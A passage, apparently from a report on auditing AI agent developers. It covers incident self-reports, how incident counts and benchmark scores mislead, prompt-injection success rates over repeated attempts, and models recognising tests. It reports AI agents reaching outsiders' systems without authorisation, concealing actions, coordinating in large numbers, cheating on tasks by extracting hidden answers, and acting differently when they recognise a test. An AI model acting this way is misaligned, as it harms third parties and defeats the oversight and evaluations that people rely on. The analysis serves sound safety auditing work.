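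The auditor would also divide the 81 days into the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. If staff found the tip on 5 October, Anthropic reported it quickly but had a serious gap in its monitoring. If they found it in July, the monitoring worked and somebody decided to wait. These problems need different remedies, and only the internal alerts and messages would show which one Anthropic had.

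Anthropic's search for more serious incidents shows how much a self-report depends on where the company looks. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

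In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

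That result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that finds each incident half the time would still find all four known ones in about 6% of attempts, since 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so finding them is weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

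### What a self-report and an outside inquiry can establish

On 28 July 2026, a day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer. The inquiry at OpenAI covered close equivalents of six of them and left out the three in the last rows of the table. OpenAI also asked whether the benchmark had contributed, and METR found that the impossible tasks had. The right-hand column draws on what Anthropic has published about its own incidents.

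| Question | METR on OpenAI's agents | Anthropic on its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Several, including Claude Mythos 5 and an early Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What were their instructions? | To use only one specified flaw | In the four cybersecurity cases, to attack what they were told was a simulation |
| What happened, in order? | A detailed account of 7 to 13 July | A public transcript of one case |
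| How did they reason? | They knew the attack was outside their task | In one rerun, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and continued |
| Did they conceal anything? | Yes, on a small scale | No, in the four cases |
| Did they work together? | Yes, about 1,200 of them | No, in the four cases |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | Not covered | A search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe |
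| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | Not covered | Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers made it clearer that the target was real |
| How did training cause it, and what would fix it? | Not covered | Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely |

Anthropic has addressed the three questions that METR could not, which require the most access. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to be able to run every model involved in such work, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred there. For more thorough inquiries, METR also suggested retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, METR had the transcripts and the interviews but not the rest.

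A developer has all of this, so it can explain causes in much more depth in a self-report. But the company also chooses which incidents to describe, decides how severe they were and rarely investigates its own managers. Readers have to trust Anthropic's conclusion that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases make that conclusion harder to trust because they involved a model filling in web forms, not conducting a cyberattack, though Anthropic considers them much less severe.

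Outside investigators are better than the company at testing its interpretation and at stating what the evidence leaves out. Their involvement also seems to improve the company's own work. OpenAI released four times as many transcripts after METR complained about missing data, and Anthropic discovered its fourth incident only because it was preparing files for METR. But investigators working on the company's premises still have to rely on what it tells them at many points. METR had to take OpenAI's word that nothing critical happened between 26 June and 6 July and that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction.

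Two reports on the same incident may not independently confirm each other. OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had drawn partly on METR's work, while METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims.

An outsider who already holds the records can find out much more about an incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its own hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. Because the institute had run the tests, it didn't need Anthropic's help to find out what had happened. It could also give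 a rate, about one run in five, which reports of incidents in ordinary use almost never include.

### Why incident counts mislead

People who compare developers naturally want to know how many incidents each has had, but the public sees only the incidents that a company both noticed and disclosed:

reported incidents = incidents that occurred × share detected × share disclosed

| | Firm A | Firm B |
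|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 20 | 60 |
| Share detected | 90% | 50% |
| Share of those disclosed | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents reported | about 16 | 6 |

Firm B had three times as many incidents as Firm A but reported fewer than half as many. If Firm B bought better monitoring and detected 90% of its incidents, its reports would rise from 6 to about 11, and it would look almost twice as dangerous even though it had become safer. The laws that require incident reports cover only a few extreme kinds of incident, so a company worried about its reputation can usually keep its number down by not reporting the rest.

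Public registers have the same problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its 1 September entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), records unauthorised access to three organisations between April and July. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed the case from January. That case happened six months before the attack on Hugging Face, which was the first incident the public heard about.

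Incidents that harm outsiders are more likely to become public, because the victim may disclose them first, as Hugging Face did. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because of the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, similar failures may still be secret at companies whose agents happened not to harm outsiders.

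Even when a developer counts honestly, the total depends on what it treats as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700, and the British tests could count as one or nine. Comparisons between firms also depend on how much their agents are used. If Firm B's agents did ten times as much work as Firm A's, Firm B would have had fewer incidents per task, despite its total of 60.

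An auditor with access to Firm B's private incident log could improve on the public count by including all 30 incidents the firm detected, whether or not it disclosed them. To estimate how many the firm missed, the auditor could plant 40 harmless imitations of harmful actions. If the firm noticed 20 of them, the estimated total would be 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 incidents, with a range of roughly 45 to 90 because 40 is a small sample. This estimate would be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than the planted ones.

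The log should also record who noticed each incident first. If customers, victims or journalists found most of them, the company's monitoring is probably missing many others that had no victim to complain.

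## Why developers are hard to compare

Test scores, like incident counts, can be accurate and still mislead people who compare developers. Two companies may have examined different parts of their agents, attacked them in different ways or tested versions they have since replaced. An auditor can correct for some of these differences, but only after working out how each one affects the scores.

### Developers control different layers

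OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Work, while HubSpot can't retrain the model behind a Breeze agent. A scorecard with many training questions would lower HubSpot's score for work it doesn't do. One that covered only default permissions would leave out most of OpenAI's work.

Developers are also hard to compare because many build their agents on the same models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If two companies' agents both ignore a malicious instruction, the reason may be that both use a model a third company trained to resist such instructions.

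An auditor can partly separate the developer's contribution to safety from the model's by running the same attacks twice, first on the model in a very simple scaffold and then on the finished product. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed in the simple scaffold and 5 succeed against Breeze, HubSpot's additions have prevented most of the successful attacks. If 40 succeed against Breeze, HubSpot has made the model less safe. This test requires access to the exact model that Breeze uses, and the result applies only to that combination of model and product. When two developers have very different roles, an auditor can compare them more fairly on the layers both control, such as permissions, approval and logs.

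### The scaffold changes the score

Until recently, few people had compared agents under equal conditions. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton project, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks and nine models. They found that only two of the benchmarks had earlier results for at least four of the models with the same scaffold. They then carried out 21,730 runs of their own, which cost about $40,000.

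On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, the scaffold can matter as much as the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reconstructs the model and scaffold behind the entries on the test's public leaderboard. When the same model appeared in several scaffolds, its best and worst scores differed by a median of 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points when the same scaffold ran several models. These entries were not a controlled experiment, and a skilled team may choose a better model as well as build a better scaffold, so the figures don't prove that scaffolds matter more. But a buyer who sees only the model's name can't tell how much the scaffold contributed to the score.

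Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the share of customer-service tasks that three models solved under four scaffold settings.

| Scaffold setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| Few-shot | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| Act | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| ReAct | 53% | 47% | 40% |

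GPT-4o ties for first place under "act" and comes last under "ReAct". This shows that rankings can change, but the test is too small to show how often they do, since a single task was worth nearly seven points.

Which model looks safer can also depend on the instructions the models are given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the company's models caused bad outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data, in adversarial workplace tasks. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rate of 19.7% against 18.8%. With those instructions, which users get by default, Luna did slightly better, at 7.2% against 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was less than a fifth of Sol's without the instructions and more than a third of Sol's with them.

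*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings would hold up if conditions changed, using 22 benchmarks that included Princeton's. Its measure of reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between a test's scores and the scores that would result from averaging over all the conditions the ranking is meant to cover. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models.

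Adding more tasks does little to improve a ranking of models. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / *n*)

where σ²_M is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, σ²_MA is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight. Most of the Princeton benchmarks had only two. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

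This is fairly good news for auditors of finished agents, because comparisons of products as sold are more reliable. But these benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent completes its task, so safety rankings could be less stable. A result about two products also doesn't establish whose model is safer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which ran each of three models in three scaffolds, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated. Agents in one scaffold fixed problems directly 82% of the time, compared with 49% in another.

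### One model, five results

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published five figures on how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists prompt injection. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the first two, scores of 1.000 and 0.910, which we take to be the share of attacks that failed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added two more in August. The fifth is a comparison figure in the GPT-6 Astra card.

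| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connected apps | 0% |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 9% |
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, through tools and outside content | 3.77% |
| Attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, with 15 attempts per scenario | 27% |

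All five can be correct. OpenAI's marketing department could choose the first and a competitor's could choose the last.

Reported attack success rates vary partly because developers allow different numbers of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 1% success rate per attempt becomes about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. One developer could therefore report that its agent resists 99% of attacks, and another that 63% of attackers succeed within a hundred attempts, even if the two agents are equally safe.

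This formula can't reliably convert every developer's figure to the same number of attempts, because real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark got past that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from the 4.7% figure, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, so further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

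The number of attempts an attacker gets can reverse a ranking. For example, attacks on agent X might succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on agent Y succeed 10% of the time in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest. X is safer against a single attempt, which has a 1% chance of success compared with 2% for Y. Over a hundred attempts, Y is much safer, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 20% for Y and 63% for X. The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone who can email the expense agent a new receipt every hour is closer to the hundred-attempt case.

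Results also depend on the agent's task. Citing the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A comparison by VentureBeat of documents from the spring of 2026 shows how little the developers' reports had in common.

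| Developer and model | Published tests of prompt injection | Attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | 1, 10 and 100 on one benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connected apps | A single score |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | None |
| Meta, Llama | A public benchmark of 97 tasks | No results for repeated attempts |

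OpenAI has since reported results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts on GPT-6 Astra. Both companies now report a figure for 10 attempts, but they used different sets of attacks, so readers still can't compare the figures.

The strength of the attacker can matter more than any of these settings. When OpenAI had GPT-Red and people attack GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them and people did in 13%. A company that used only human testers could have published a much better result for the same model. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, also found that models ranked differently when the attack came in a single message than when it ran over a whole conversation (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*).

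A developer may also train its model against the same attacker that it later uses for testing. OpenAI both trains and tests with GPT-Red. In its GPT-Red tests, Astra's failure rate was 0.21%, about 18 times lower than Sol's. On Gray Swan's attacks, Astra's rate was 8.5%, only about three times lower than Sol's. Astra did better than Sol in both tests, but an auditor should rely more on Gray Swan's because OpenAI didn't build it.

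Finally, results depend on what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. A developer could greatly change its model's ranking by choosing how to count cheating, and readers wouldn't know if it didn't disclose the rule it used.

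### Versions change between tests

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) found that the new version scored four points higher on the firm's overall index and 12 points higher on a test of work in a computer terminal. If an auditor had tested GPT-6 Sol the week before and a rival that week, the comparison would have been out of date before they could publish it.

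The name of a model or scaffold doesn't always identify a specific version. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers may supply compressed versions. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, three entries listed under the same scaffold and Claude model solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks, presumably because the team had improved the scaffold between submissions.

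Developers also change their tests. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores. That was reasonable, since a test can't distinguish between models that all pass it, but readers can no longer compare Astra with earlier models on those tests. OpenAI did publish results for GPT-5.6 Sol on both the old and the new tests, so readers have one model that links the two sets. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health test nearly three weeks after publication because the original set-up had been wrong.

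An auditor can reduce these problems by testing all the agents in the same week, recording each build, and including a reference agent that never changes, such as a model with downloadable weights in a fixed scaffold. If the reference agent's score rises from 60% to 68% between two rounds, the test has probably become easier, and a similar rise for a commercial agent is weak evidence that the agent has improved. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions change. Rankings need the same rule, even if some entries expire after a week.

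### Models may recognise a test

OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of their behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

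Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective or a false one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the experiment, puts the swing for GPT-6.1 Sol at 74 percentage points.

The gap between behavior in tests and in real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about a test's purpose. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might work around a restriction that it would otherwise respect. This is a serious problem for comparing developers, because a model that guesses a test's purpose correctly will look safer than one that doesn't, even if both behave identically in real use.

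The experiment with stated objectives is good evidence that a model's understanding of a test can change its score. The evidence that wrong guesses explain the gap between test results and real use is weaker, because it is only a correlation. The finding also suits OpenAI, since it implies that its agents are safer than their test results suggest. Outsiders can't check the figures for real use because, as OpenAI notes, users' conversations are private.

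Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably show how often it recognizes a test. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested less often than an earlier model, but warned that it might be less aware of tests or might only be expressing its awareness less. Forkast concluded that the model had learned not to express its awareness, which goes further than Apollo did.

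An auditor can at least measure how much each score depends on the stated objective. The auditor would run the same test with no stated objective, the true one and a false one, and publish all three results. If agent A scores 70%, 75% and 66%, and agent B scores 72%, 95% and 21%, B's score depends so heavily on the stated objective that its two-point lead without one is no basis for ranking it above A.

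Another remedy is to build realistic test tasks from real past work. For its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took earlier coding sessions by its own staff, had the new model continue them from a chosen point, and used another model to imitate the tools. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones, it was wrong 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An outside auditor could test the expense agent in a similar way on one employer's old claims, if the employer and its staff agreed, though the results might not apply to other workplaces.

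### Missing answers and weights

A scorecard needs a rule for questions that a developer hasn't answered. Suppose it covers eight practices. Developer A discloses all eight, and five are adequate. Developer B discloses two, and both are adequate.

| How the scorecard treats silence | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 5/8 | 2/8 | A |
| As missing, so that only disclosed practices count | 63% | 100% | B |
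| As unknown | 5/8 | Between 2/8 and 8/8 | Can't say |

Counting undisclosed practices as failures gives developers a reason to disclose, but the score then combines openness with safety. Counting only disclosed practices is worse, because developer A could raise its score to 100% by deleting its three bad answers. The third method is the only accurate one, though it often doesn't show which developer is safer.

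An auditor who has to choose anyway must assume how likely each of B's six undisclosed practices is to be adequate. If the chance is 50%, A and B each have about a one-in-three chance of being ahead, and otherwise they tie. But companies are more likely to publish good news, so the chance may be lower. If it is 30%, A has a 74% chance of being ahead and B has a 7% chance. Because the ranking depends on this assumption, the auditor should report the two together.

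The weight given to each category can change which developer ranks higher, even when no data is missing. Suppose developer A scores 90 for reporting and 50 for technical safeguards, while developer B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 65. If reporting counts for only 30% of the total, B leads by 67 to 62. They tie when reporting counts for 40%.

People can reasonably disagree about whether reporting deserves more than 40% of the weight. The Future of Life Institute's index averages scores across six domains, so information sharing counts as much as current harms, but a customer who wants an agent that doesn't leak data might care far more about the harms. An auditor can publish the weight at which the ranking changes and let readers decide. If developer A is better than developer B on every criterion, no choice of weights can put B ahead, and the auditor can rank A higher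 with much more confidence.

### Which remedies work

A single auditor who applies one protocol to every developer removes many of these differences. METR came close to this in its assessment of four companies, although it tried not to invite comparisons between them. But a single auditor's blind spots affect every result, and one protocol may suit some models better than others. For example, METR thinks a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A second auditor with a different scaffold could check whether the developers still rank in the same order.

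Shared tasks are easier to arrange because developers don't have to let an auditor in. For example, Gray Swan designed a competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and Dziemian (2026) reported that every model failed at least some of the time. Readers could compare those models on the same set of scenarios, which they still can't do with the companies' system cards.

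Developers can train on shared tasks once they are public. Agents can also find the answers. Kapoor and colleagues saw some agents search for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The organisers therefore need to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. They should also spread the tasks across several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that dividing the same number of tasks among nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

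Testing every model with the same settings is not always fair. Kapoor and colleagues found that instructing models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most runs, so using the maximum for every model could put some at a disadvantage. One benchmark's instruction not to guess also lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes withheld correct answers when uncertain. For buyers, the most useful approach is to test each product with the settings its customers receive, then repeat the test with the same settings for all products to see how much of the difference remains.

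A minimum disclosure form would cost the least. For prompt injection, it could require developers to report the build and date, the active safeguards, the kind of attacker, the definition of success, and the attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Developers should also report the share of harmless tasks the agent completed. They could answer "not reported", but readers would see that next to a competitor's figure. The form wouldn't make different attacks equally difficult, so it would be a poor substitute for shared tasks. It could also become the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues warn about if companies filled in every box with results from weak tests.

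Publishing uncertainty ranges would prevent many false rankings. Suppose 6 of 300 attacks succeed against one expense agent and 12 of 300 against another. The second rate is twice the first, but the 95% ranges overlap, at roughly 0.7% to 4.3% and 2.1% to 6.9%. If the agents were equally safe, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven, so the auditor should report that the results don't show which is safer. The ranges cover only chance and leave out uncertainty about scaffolds, attackers and whether the agents recognized the test.

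Comparing developers on one criterion at a time avoids having to decide how much each criterion should count. It also lets buyers focus on the criteria that matter to them, since a hospital and a marketing agency may worry about different failures. However, a company can advertise the one criterion on which it ranked first and leave out the rest.

### Do public rankings help?

The best argument for an overall ranking is that people read it. A chief executive who would ignore 40 separate tables may notice that their company ranks seventh out of nine, and so may customers and journalists. OpenAI's reporting on prompt injection improved during 2026, from a single score in April to results for repeated attempts on an outside benchmark in September. Press comparisons with Anthropic may have contributed, but OpenAI's old tests had also stopped being useful, so the timing is weak evidence that the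 comparisons caused the change.

The argument against ranking developers is that most rankings rely on documents and so, like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, partly reward the effort a company puts into paperwork. Companies that disclose more can also get worse publicity. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic had published the most detailed results, but the article led with attackers' 31% success rate at hijacking its browser agent before safeguards engaged. Google had published no prompt-injection result that could have become a headline.

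Rankings are worth publishing when they cover one kind of failure, someone other than the developer has run the tests, and the order stays the same under reasonable changes in the method. For practices that only documents can reveal, a table showing which companies answered would put pressure on those that didn't, without being presented as a measure of safety. An overall rank adds little to these except an easily remembered number, which might have been different if the weights had changed slightly.
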